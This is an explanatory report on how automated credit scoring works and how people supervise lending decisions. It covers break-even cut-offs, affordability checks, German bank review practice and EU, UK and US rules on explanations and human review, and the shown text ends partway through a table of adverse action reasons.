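# Human supervision of automated lending decisions: legal compliance and borrowers' circumstances

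## How an automated lending decision is made and where people supervise it

Automated lending is the use of statistical scores and written rules to decide who may borrow, how much and at what price. Lenders first used scoring to make their staff's decisions better and more consistent. They later used it to automate those decisions because applications had become so numerous, as Thomas recounts in *Consumer Credit Modelling*. People still write the rules, approve the models, decide the cases the system leaves undecided and monitor the loans. Their supervision is meant to keep decisions within the law and to catch circumstances in a borrower's life that the data leave out. Both aims bear on the creditworthiness assessment, the lender's judgement of whether an applicant is likely to repay and can afford to.

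### From the application to the open account

An applicant who wants to borrow 9,000 euros over four years, for example, enters her income, job, housing costs, dependants and existing debts on the bank's website or with an adviser at a branch. Mistakes at this stage carry through to every later step. For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who work in or around German consumer lending. One banking expert complained that online forms have no free-text field, so an applicant whose situation does not fit the boxes cannot describe it. An adviser at a branch can help her fit her finances into the form, but online she does this alone.

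If she already has an account there, the bank then checks its own records of her income, spending and payment history. It also buys a score from a credit bureau, a company that pools repayment records from many lenders. In Germany the bureau is usually Schufa, and its score reflects factors such as missed payments, credit cards and current loans. The data that bureaus hold varies widely by country. Thomas, writing in the early 2000s, contrasted the United States, where a bureau could list all of a person's credit lines, with some European countries, where it held only official public records.

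From all this the lender's model calculates its own credit score, a number that ranks applicants by their estimated chance of default. Somebody has to define default first, and Thomas gives a typical definition: missing three payments in a row within the next 12 months. The model's builders take past borrowers, note which of them defaulted in that sense, and look for the characteristics that separated them from the rest. The most common method in Thomas's account is logistic regression, which fits the equation

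log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₘXₘ

Here p is the chance of default, each X is a characteristic such as years in the current job, and each w is a weight that the builders estimate from the past data. Lenders usually reverse the scale so that a high score means a low risk.

The method does not explain why borrowers default. Thomas calls the philosophy pragmatic because builders considered any characteristic that improved the prediction and did not try to model causes. The past data are also incomplete because a lender can observe repayment only for people who were given a loan, a problem known as selective labels. Lieli and White acknowledge this problem in *The Construction of Empirical Credit Scoring Rules Based on Maximization Principles* but set it aside to keep their analysis manageable.

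Alongside the score, lenders apply policy rules, which are fixed conditions such as a minimum age or no current insolvency. An applicant who fails one is declined or reviewed further, whatever her score. Züger and colleagues report that managers in the German banks decide on the rules and IT staff build them into the system. Interest rates, anti-discrimination law and shortages of skilled staff influence which rules the managers choose.

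Next the system compares the score with a cut-off, the score at which the recommendation changes from approve to decline. The *Cut-Off Score* entry in the Open Risk Manual, an online risk management handbook, uses the term "hard cut-off" for a threshold that decides the application by itself. A lender can instead have the system send the application to a person to decide, which is called a referral. If that person departs from the system's recommendation, the decision is called an override. A low-side override approves an applicant below the cut-off, and a high-side override declines one above it.

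The lender also sets a price for each approved applicant. Under risk-based pricing, which was still new to consumer credit when Thomas wrote, people with a higher estimated risk pay a higher interest rate for the same product. The lender then gives the applicant the outcome by letter or on screen. In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant or offers worse terms must provide an adverse action notice with the specific main reasons. The banking experts interviewed by Züger and colleagues thought German consumers know too little about the lending criteria, both in general and in their own case.

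Once the account is open, the lender keeps scoring the customer on payments and purchases. Thomas reports that these behavioural scores sometimes started from as many as 1,000 variables, and that lenders used them for decisions customers had not requested, including increases in credit limits. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending in the United Kingdom, treats a significant increase much like a new loan. Its *CONC 5.2A Creditworthiness assessment* (2018) requires the lender to make a fresh assessment before granting a significant increase, and to do the same when several small increases add up to a significant one. The lender must assume in this assessment that the customer will draw the whole new limit at the earliest opportunity.

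### The break-even cut-off

The lenders Thomas describes set their cut-offs by judgement, or by looking at the share of applicants they would accept and how many more good borrowers they would gain for each extra bad one if they lowered the cut-off slightly. For that purpose, a model only has to rank applicants correctly. A lender that wants to know which loans will be profitable needs an estimate of each applicant's chance of default.

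Let p be that chance, m the lender's margin if the borrower repays, and L its loss if she does not. Approving the loan earns, on average,

(1 − p) × m − p × L

while declining it earns nothing. Approval therefore pays when (1 − p) × m is greater than p × L. Collecting the terms in p gives m > p × (m + L), and so the rule is to approve if

p < m / (m + L)

With a margin of 600 euros on a repaid loan and a loss of 5,400 euros on a default, the lender breaks even at a default risk of 600 / (600 + 5,400), or 10%. Of 100 loans at that risk, the 90 that are repaid earn a total of 54,000 euros, and the 10 that default lose the same amount.

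Lieli and White state the same rule in terms of repayment, with the lender approving a loan if the chance of repayment exceeds 1 / (1 + m/L), which is 90% in this example. In their version, the margin m and the loss L are present values relative to investing the money in a government bond, and the lender recovers part of the principal after a default. Both then depend on the loan's size, length and interest rate, so a single cut-off for every loan cannot be the most profitable policy.

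*Do We Need Cut Offs* (McNab and Scallan, 2011) illustrates the size of the effect with two applicants who would both pay 10% interest. Gerard wants £10,000 over 60 months and has an 8% chance of default. Helen wants £2,000 over 24 months and has a 6% chance. A lender that rejects anyone with a chance of default above 7% would reject Gerard, whose loan would contribute £219, and accept Helen, whose loan would lose £12. The calculation includes an administration cost of £25 a year, which is 0.25% of Gerard's loan and 1.25% of Helen's.

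The rule treats p as known, but the lender has only an estimate. This matters to anyone who reviews decisions near the cutoff. An applicant with an estimated 9% chance of default and a true chance of 12% passes the test, but lending to such applicants loses money on average. A model can rank applicants well by risk and still underestimate the risk of every one, so good ranking doesn't prevent this error.

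### Why a low chance of default does not make a loan affordable

The L in the formula is the lender's loss, and the calculation leaves out harm to the borrower. A higher price can make a loan more attractive to the lender and more of a burden for the borrower. If the lender charges enough to double its margin to 1,200 euros, the break-even point rises to 1,200 / 6,600, or about 18%. An applicant with a 12% chance of default then looks profitable despite her higher instalments, as long as the higher price does not raise her chance of default too far.

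A loan is affordable if the borrower can make the payments from income or savings and still meet ordinary living costs. In its consultation paper *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit* (2017), the FCA called credit risk a "lender-focused" test and affordability a "borrower-focused" one. It accepted that the two overlap considerably, since most people who cannot afford a loan are also more likely to default on it. But lenders have a strong commercial reason to check credit risk and may have too little reason to check affordability, because some customers are profitable to lend to even though they cannot afford the credit.

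The applicant for 9,000 euros could be one of them. If she takes home 2,100 euros a month, spends 1,950 on essentials and existing debts, and the new instalment is 220, she would be 70 euros short every month. She has never missed a payment, and the model estimates her chance of default at 4%, far below the 10% break-even point. She might well repay in full by cutting back on food or letting a credit card balance grow.

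When a model is trained to predict missed payments, a borrower who pays on time by going without essentials counts as a good borrower in its data. The prediction that this borrower will pay is correct, so more data of the same kind would improve predictions of default but would not reveal the hardship. The lender has to assess separately whether the borrower can repay without hardship, using information on income and spending.

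Under the FCA's rules, the customer must be able to repay as payments fall due, out of income or savings, without borrowing more, missing other contractual or statutory payments or suffering a significant adverse impact on her finances. The lender may not count a guarantee or other security towards affordability. A customer's own statement of her income is generally not enough without independent evidence, and if a fall in income is reasonably foreseeable, the lender must estimate it. For essential spending, the lender may use statistical averages unless it has reason to suspect that her costs are significantly higher, for example because she has more dependants than the people on whom the averages are based.

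These checks produce errors too. The FCA acknowledged in 2017 that some borrowers will get credit that turns out to be unaffordable and others will be refused credit they could have managed. It said that eliminating either error would cost too much or increase the other. Its research on high-cost short-term credit found that applicants whose consumer debts came near or above their annual net income had a significantly higher risk of financial distress. The regulator still chose not to make lenders calculate a debt-to-income ratio, partly because the data may be lacking.

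### Green, yellow and red in German banks

In the banks that Züger and colleagues describe, the system presents its recommendation as a traffic light. Green means front-office staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation. The loan officer then contacts a risk analyst, who looks at additional criteria and can decide largely independently of the system. The bankers call this involvement of a second person the "four-eyes" principle.

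Accounts differ on how much freedom staff have when the light is green or red. Züger and colleagues report that staff can depart from the recommendation in special circumstances, or skip the automated route and process the case by hand, as one bank did for parents on parental leave. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), the research institute behind the study, describes a smaller role for front-desk staff. According to its summary, *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), they have no authority to decide where the data are clear, and make decisions only in exceptional cases. The accounts may differ because practice varies from bank to bank.

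The systems behind the lights applied if-then rules set by management and did not learn from data. Managers told the researchers this explicitly, yet some employees who worked closely with the system every day called it AI. An employee who believes the system learns may expect it to have learned to handle an unusual kind of income, but a rule-based system treats that income the same way every time until somebody rewrites the rule. HIIG warns that staff who do not understand the technology may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

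The evidence comes from 13 interviews, supplemented by an expert roundtable, and concerns German loans of up to about one million euros. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included representatives of Schufa and BaFin, the German financial regulator. Such interviews are good evidence of how a process runs and what staff believe about it, but they cannot establish how often the light turns yellow or whether the analysts' decisions are better than the system's.

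### Three kinds of supervision

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month. Its system recommends approving 5,500 and declining 3,000, and refers the other 1,500 to staff. People can supervise these decisions by approving the system before use, reviewing individual cases and monitoring results across cases.

Approval before use affects all 10,000 applications because it covers the definition of default, the data, the model, the policy rules and the cut-off. In the European Union, the *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) of the European Banking Authority (EBA) set standards for credit from the first decision through the life of the loan. According to the text reproduced in the Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*, a lender should document a model's methodology, assumptions and data, and its approach to preventing bias. Thomas gives a reason to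 spend much of the effort on data. When researchers tried 17 scoring methods on eight sets of credit data, six different methods each performed best on at least one set, and the prevailing view was that an outdated or faulty sample does more damage than the choice of method.

Whoever approves a model also has to decide how well it must perform. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which shows how well a model ranks good borrowers above bad ones, from 0 for a random order to 1 for a perfect one. *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be* (2026) derives the minimum Gini from the lender's business target. Where 10% of all applicants would turn out to be bad borrowers, the minimum is 0.666 for a representative operating target, and the scorecard in the example has a 15% chance of reaching it. For a profit target, the minimum falls to 0.536, and the same scorecard has an 86% chance. An approver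 therefore needs to know which target applies to tell whether the model passes. Neither figure measures whether borrowers can afford their loans.

Staff review individual cases only among the 1,500 referred applications, 15% of the total. Only during this review can someone phone the applicant, read a document that the form had no box for, and change the outcome. For the review to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the information, competence, time and authority to do these things. Staff may simply carry out the system's recommendation on the other 8,500 applications. Züger and colleagues point out that the EU's rules on automated decisions still apply when a person merely accepts a system's output.

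Monitoring covers approval rates, defaults at each score, overrides and complaints across many decisions. The EBA expects lenders to monitor how automated decisions affect the quality of the whole portfolio, and German banks add periodic internal and external audits. At the example lender, a faulty rule that counted one type of benefit income as zero could turn 60 sound applications a month into declines, or 2% of the 3,000 declines. None of the 60 would reach a reviewer, because the system refers only unclear cases and each file on its own would look like an ordinary refusal for low income. Comparing decline rates by type of income would expose the fault within a month or two.

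Problems show up in default rates much later. If default is measured over 12 months, the lender waits a year to learn how one month's approvals turned out. It has no repayment records for the 3,000 applicants it declined.

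## When an applicant can demand a human review: the European Union and the United Kingdom

At the example lender, no reviewer considers the 3,000 applications that the system declines each month. A refused applicant may know something that would change the outcome, such as a benefit payment that the system counted as zero. She can get the error corrected only if she learns what went wrong and can reach a person with the power to change the decision. Two European Union laws help her do this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a system makes alone, and a consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers any credit assessment that involves automation. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened the rule on automated decisions in 2026.

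### Decisions that a system takes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's introductory text is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a lender can break it even if no applicant has complained.

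A lender may leave the decision to a system only if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The Court expects any national law that authorises such decisions to provide the same minimum. The system may use data on health, ethnic origin and other special categories only with her explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law.

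Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 explain what "solely" means in Article 22. In the authorities' view, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome, and a token gesture is not enough. At the example lender, the 8,500 applications that the system approves or declines would fall under Article 22 even if an employee clicked to confirm each result. The 1,500 referred applications would mostly fall outside it, because an analyst decides them. But the lender would have trouble defending that position if the analyst spent a minute on each file and always followed the score.

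### When the bureau's score is itself the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from Schufa. She asked Schufa to show her the data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she sued the authority in a Wiesbaden court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

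The Court rejected Schufa's argument that the bureau had made no decision. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and held that a bureau makes an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to give credit. The Court pointed out that under Schufa's argument, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either company. The bureau would not have owed her one, and the lender did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

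The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on the score. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A lender can test its own practice in the same way. Suppose 400 applicants in a month have a bureau score below the bank's threshold. If staff approve four of them, the score decides 99% of these cases, much as it did in the ruling. If they approve 120 after looking at income and savings, the score is one factor among several. The courts have not yet decided where the line falls between these figures.

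This affects lenders that thought a human signature was enough to keep a decision from being automated. If a loan officer nearly always refuses applicants with a low bureau score, the bureau has already made an automated decision, even if the officer is competent and has the authority to decide. The bureau itself then needs one of the three exceptions. The contract exception fits it poorly because the applicant's contract is with the lender. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law supplied another, since the existing provision regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

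Germany has since tightened its rules on scoring. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026), an article on a business press portal, a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act bars scores calculated from age, sex, name, address or the payments into and out of a bank account, and gives people a right to learn the criteria and their weights. The article does not settle how far these limits apply to a bank's own scorecards. It advises each bank to check its models separately, a check that matters most for lenders that score applicants on their account transactions.

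### What an explanation has to contain

An applicant cannot contest a refusal effectively without knowing what led to it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", yet the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good.

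An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her verify this, he also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice held instead that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, even if the calculation is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy the law, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

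The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the applicant how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A lender with a points-based scorecard can do this easily. Suppose an applicant scores 582 and the cut-off is 600. She earned 10 points for seven months in her current job, and two years would have earned her 35. The lender can tell her that with two years in the job she would have scored 607 and passed. She then knows that the length of her employment counted against her, and if she has actually worked there for three years, she can see what to correct.

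Such an explanation helps her only if it describes the calculation that produced the refusal. In the Austrian case, the stated result contradicted the actual result, and the Court held that the company must explain how it reached the actual one. A lender that generates its explanations with separate software therefore has to check them against the scoring model. An applicant can verify the underlying data under a different part of Article 15, which lets her see the data an organisation holds about her. An applicant who suspects an error should ask for both the explanation and the data.

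Companies often cite trade secrecy when they refuse to explain scores, as both Schufa and Dun & Bradstreet did. The Court left trade secrets protected, but a company that believes an explanation would reveal one, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

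German authorities have fined financial companies for failing to explain automated credit refusals adequately. In May 2023, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank 300,000 euros after it automatically refused a customer's online application for a credit card. The customer had a good Schufa score and a regular high income. When he asked about the refusal, the bank described its scoring in general terms and would not say why it rated him as a poor risk. In September 2025, Hamburg's commissioner announced a fine of about 492,000 euros against a company that had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit standing and then failed to explain the decisions adequately when they asked. Both companies failed in how they answered their customers, and an employee with access to the real reasons could have prevented this.

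### Assessments that merely involve automation

Article 22 does not cover an applicant whose file a person really did consider. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit closes much of that gap. Its Article 18, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (2023), applies where the creditworthiness assessment "involves" the automated processing of personal data. The example lender's system scores all 10,000 applicants before a person looks at their applications, so all 10,000 have the right to demand a human review, including the 1,500 whose applications an analyst decided and who may therefore fall outside Article 22.

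The applicant can demand human intervention, which Article 18 breaks down into three rights:

- The lender must give her a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The directive's introductory text adds that she should learn the main variables.
- She can express her own point of view to the lender.
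- She can request a review of both the creditworthiness assessment and the decision on whether to grant the credit.

A positive assessment does not guarantee a loan. If a reviewer discovers that the system ignored an applicant's pension and corrects her income, the assessment may change from negative to positive. The lender can still refuse her for another lawful reason, such as having stopped offering that kind of loan. The introductory text confirms that a positive assessment leaves the lender free to choose its customers and that a review need not lead to credit.

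A reviewer has less freedom to approve. The lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations as the contract requires, so a reviewer cannot approve an applicant out of sympathy alone. To override a low score, the reviewer needs evidence that it understates the applicant's ability to repay. According to Mittelstand Cafe, a German lender could previously grant an ordinary consumer loan as long as it had no serious doubts about the borrower, but now needs a positive finding that she will probably repay. If the lender gets the assessment wrong, it cannot later cancel the loan or worsen its terms for that reason, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

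Article 18 sets no time limit for the review, does not require a different person from the original decision-maker, and does not specify which documents the reviewer must examine. It does require lenders to document their assessment procedures and the information they used, which gives a later reviewer a record to work from. Lenders also may not base the assessment exclusively on the applicant's credit history, so a reviewer who only rereads the credit bureau report would repeat a practice the law prohibits.

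According to Mittelstand Cafe, the German law forbids lenders from tying the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to the number or share of applications they approve. This removes one reason to approve unaffordable loans. The rule as described does not cover targets for the number of files completed per hour, which could still push reviewers towards confirming the system's result.

Article 18 requires the lender to tell the applicant about her right to human intervention. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. Where applicable, it must also say that the assessment is based on automated processing and explain how to contest the decision. The rule on refusal notices uses the words "based on", which a lender might read more narrowly than "involves", the word used for the right itself. It is therefore safer to include the information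 about automated processing and contesting the decision in every refusal.

### Which loans and which data the directive covers

The directive applies to consumer credit up to 100,000 euros. It covers loans below 200 euros, interest-free credit and "buy now, pay later" schemes, most of which the 2008 directive left out. It still does not cover shops that give their own customers up to 50 days to pay (14 days for large online sellers), provided they charge no interest and no third party offers the credit. Mortgages fall under a separate directive, but this one covers home renovation loans even above 100,000 euros if they are not secured on property.

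The applicant must also be a consumer, which Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* (2026) summarises as a natural person acting outside her trade, business or profession. A self-employed baker who borrows 20,000 euros for an oven cannot use Article 18, but she can use Article 22 of the GDPR because it protects any natural person and has no upper limit on the loan. The same applies to somebody seeking a 300,000-euro mortgage. Both applicants must show that the decision was solely automated, or that the lender drew strongly on an automated score.

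Lenders must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and verify it against independent documents where necessary. They may not use social networks as a source. A lender therefore cannot refuse an applicant because she posted about an expensive holiday, and a reviewer who searches for her profile for more context is collecting information that the law excludes.

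The directive also bars lenders from basing the assessment on the special categories of data that the GDPR protects, including health data, which makes some reviews awkward. An applicant might explain that she missed four payments during cancer treatment and has since returned to full-time work. Her illness is health data, but her return to work and present income are financial facts. A reviewer can ask for recent payslips and weigh the missed payments against her restored income without recording the diagnosis. The directive's introductory text says that lenders should take account of specific circumstances and mentions loans for exceptional health care expenses, so lenders are not expected to ignore every consequence of illness.

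### Where the directive has become national law

A refused applicant in Madrid may be unable to use these rights in practice. A directive takes effect through national legislation, whereas a regulation such as the GDPR applies directly in every member state, as the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2023) explains. Member states had to adopt that legislation by 20 November 2025 and apply it from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). Most missed the first date, and in January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 states for failing to notify it of full transposition. Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists every member state except Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia.

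On 1 October 2026, seven weeks before the rules were due to apply, 16 member states had still not notified the Commission that they had fully written the rules into national law. Infobae's *Bruselas da un ultimátum a España para adaptar las normas europeas* (2026) names Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. The Commission gave them two months to comply, after which it might take them to the Court of Justice and ask for fines. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Greece, Lithuania and Sweden were on the earlier list but not this one.

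These lists record what governments have told the Commission, so they can lag behind national law. In September 2025 Vixio, a company that tracks regulation, counted France as having fully transposed the directive, but the Commission still had France on its list a year later. A lender in one of the 16 states therefore has to check the national statute itself. Until the state has passed one, a refused applicant's strongest legal basis for demanding a human review is the GDPR.

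Germany and Austria passed laws that took effect on 20 November 2026. The German act of 12 May 2026 puts the right to human intervention, an explanation and a review into section 30 of the Federal Data Protection Act. Loans agreed before 20 November generally remain under the old rules. According to the law firm Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *Das Verbraucherkreditänderungsgesetz* (2026), Austria's new Consumer Credit Act extends well beyond banks to retailers and some leasing companies. Many of these businesses will have little experience of reviewing credit decisions by hand.

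An Austrian applicant who asks for a review and gets no answer cannot take her claim to the banking supervisor. The Austrian Financial Market Authority (FMA, 2026) stresses that it is neither a court nor an arbitration body and does not decide individual claims. It examines whether banks organise their procedures, staff qualifications and pay so as to prevent serious or repeated breaches that affect many consumers, and its inspections may well reveal that a bank ignores requests for review.

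### The AI Act's duties for credit models

The GDPR and the credit directive both give applicants rights they can invoke. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, mostly sets requirements that developers and lenders must meet before anyone complains. Annex III of the Act classes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud.

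Article 14 requires the developer to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's recommendation when their own evidence should have led to a different decision. Article 26 requires the lender using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must also monitor the system's performance and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. A bank that develops its own scoring model has the duties of both developer and user.

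Under Article 27, a lender must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment describes where and how often the lender will use the system, which groups of people it may affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the lender will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. For a credit model, a useful assessment would name particular groups, such as recent immigrants with short credit histories, and say who checks the refusals in each group and how often, so that an auditor can test whether those checks take place.

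It is not always clear which credit systems count as AI under the Act. The Act excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people, so the traffic-light systems in German banks, which apply such rules, may fall outside it. Whether it covers an ordinary logistic regression scorecard is disputed. The scorecard's builders estimate its weights from data, which resembles machine learning, but the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 place some uses of logistic regression outside the definition of AI. These doubts do not affect the GDPR or the credit directive, which both refer to automated processing of any kind.

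The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Mittelstand Cafe reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. For just over a year, lenders in states that have transposed the credit directive must therefore offer a human review on request, but are not yet bound by the AI Act's requirements for the competence and authority of the people who oversee the model. A bank setting up its review team now would save work by meeting both standards at once.

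Banks already have many of the necessary controls because banking law requires them. In November 2025, the European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law and found no significant contradictions, though it expected banks to need some effort to integrate the two. Under the Act, a bank that follows the internal governance rules in financial services law counts as meeting the duty to monitor its AI systems, which reduces duplicate paperwork. But banking rules developed largely to keep banks solvent, and a model can protect a bank very well while wrongly refusing a small group of applicants. The fundamental rights assessment therefore adds a check for such harm, which a credit risk review may miss.

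### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK has moved in the opposite direction from the EU by loosening its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under the old rule, an organisation could take a significant decision solely by automated means only if the decision was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Now it can generally do so on any ordinary legal basis for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, as long as it provides safeguards. Tight restrictions remain for decisions that use special categories of data, such as health data.

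The safeguards resemble the old ones. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The safeguards apply to a significant decision taken without "meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement was meaningful, the organisation must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Credit scoring is profiling, so a lender whose staff follow the score closely will find it harder to argue that a person took the decision. Ministers can also issue regulations on what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

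Under the old law, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, already took the same view of token human involvement as the EU authorities. The new wording brings the statute closer to that view. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but are not bound by it, because the Court of Justice gave it after the UK had left the EU. It is therefore still an open question in UK law whether a credit bureau's score can itself be the decision.

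The government argued that the old rule was unclear and discouraged organisations from using automation that would benefit their customers. It also argued that people would keep the important protections. Critics, including the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, objected that the change turns a general prohibition into a general permission. Individuals then have to realise that a system made the decision, understand why it may be wrong and ask for a human review, which people in financial difficulty are often the least able to do.

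For an ordinary loan application, the difference may be smaller than either side suggested. A lender could already claim that automation was necessary for entering into a contract, and it already had to offer human intervention. The change matters more for decisions the customer didn't ask for. When a card company cuts a customer's credit limit because her behavioural score has fallen, automating the cut is not obviously necessary for the contract, but the company can now rely on its legitimate interests instead. A credit bureau that has no contract with the people it scores would benefit in the same way if British courts followed the SCHUFA ruling.

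UK law has no counterpart to the directive's word "involves". If an analyst in Leeds has properly considered an application and declined it, the applicant has no right to a review under Articles 22A to 22D, however much the analyst relied on the score. The applicant can still complain to the lender and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. An applicant in Munich who was refused the same loan in the same way can demand an explanation and a review.

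### Triggers, rights and dates

| Law | Trigger | Right or duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing with legal or similarly significant effects, including a bureau score on which the lender draws strongly | Prohibition with three exceptions; where the lender relies on one, human intervention, a chance to express a view and to contest the decision; explanation under Article 15 | 25 May 2018 |
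| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 | A creditworthiness assessment for consumer credit that involves automated processing of personal data | Explanation, a chance to express a view, and review of the assessment and the decision | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 27 | Use of an AI system to assess creditworthiness or establish a credit score | Oversight by competent people with authority, notice to applicants, and a fundamental rights assessment; no right to a review | 2 December 2027 |
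| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | 5 February 2026 |

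## What lenders in the United States must check and explain

A refused applicant in Chicago has fewer rights than the one in Munich. No US federal law gives borrowers a general right to have a person review a credit decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the 1974 law against discrimination in lending, entitles the applicant to the reasons for her refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute errors in her credit bureau file, and the bureau must normally investigate within 30 days. Even if the bureau corrects the file, the lender does not have to reopen her application, so she may have to apply again.

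Federal law comes closest to giving borrowers a right of review when they have fallen behind on a mortgage. If a homeowner applies for a loan modification early enough before a foreclosure sale and a large mortgage servicer refuses, she can appeal to staff who were not involved in the first decision. For a new loan, the lender may automate the whole decision, but it still needs people to make sure that the reasons it gives are true, that it does not discriminate and, if it is a bank, that it can justify its models to an examiner.

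### The duty to give specific reasons

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements ECOA through Regulation B, whose section 1002.9 governs adverse action notices. A lender that refuses a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days. The notice must state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the time limits for the second option, which give her 60 days to ask and the lender 30 days to answer.

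The lender must give its principal reasons, and cannot just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The self-employed baker whom the EU's credit directive leaves out would have a right to reasons in the United States, because ECOA also covers business credit. The procedure for business applicants is looser, however.

Under the CFPB's official interpretation of the section, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason because the applicant would find it odd. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. The lender can name a factor, such as "length of residence," without explaining how it counted against her. By contrast, the company must explain to an Austrian customer how it used her data.

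When a person takes part in the decision, the reasons depend on where the application failed:

- If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score.
- If the applicant passed the score and an analyst then declined her, which is a high-side override, the reasons must come from what the analyst reviewed.
- If the score fell in a grey band and an analyst then declined her, the reasons must come from both.
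- If a policy rule declined her automatically, for example because of a bankruptcy, the lender must name that factor.

An analyst therefore has to record the real reason when making the decision. Suppose an applicant scores 640 against a cut-off of 600, and the analyst declines her because her payslips do not match her stated income. If the file says only "declined after review", the software that writes the notices may give her weakest scored factor as the reason, such as a short credit history, even though it had nothing to do with the refusal.

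If a reviewer needs another document, such as a payslip, the lender can also send the applicant a notice that lists what is missing and sets a deadline, instead of refusing the application or guessing. If the applicant replies late, the lender may still process the application or ask for a new one, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

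### An accurate reason and a misleading one

Suppose a scorecard starts every applicant at 436 points and adds points for four factors. The cut-off is 600, and one applicant scores 571. Under the official interpretation, one method the lender can use is to compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off.

| Factor | Her points | Average at the cut-off | Shortfall |
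|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 18 | 49 | 31 |
| Time in current job | 22 | 30 | 8 |
| Recent applications for credit | 40 | 33 | −7 |
| Missed payments | 55 | 52 | −3 |

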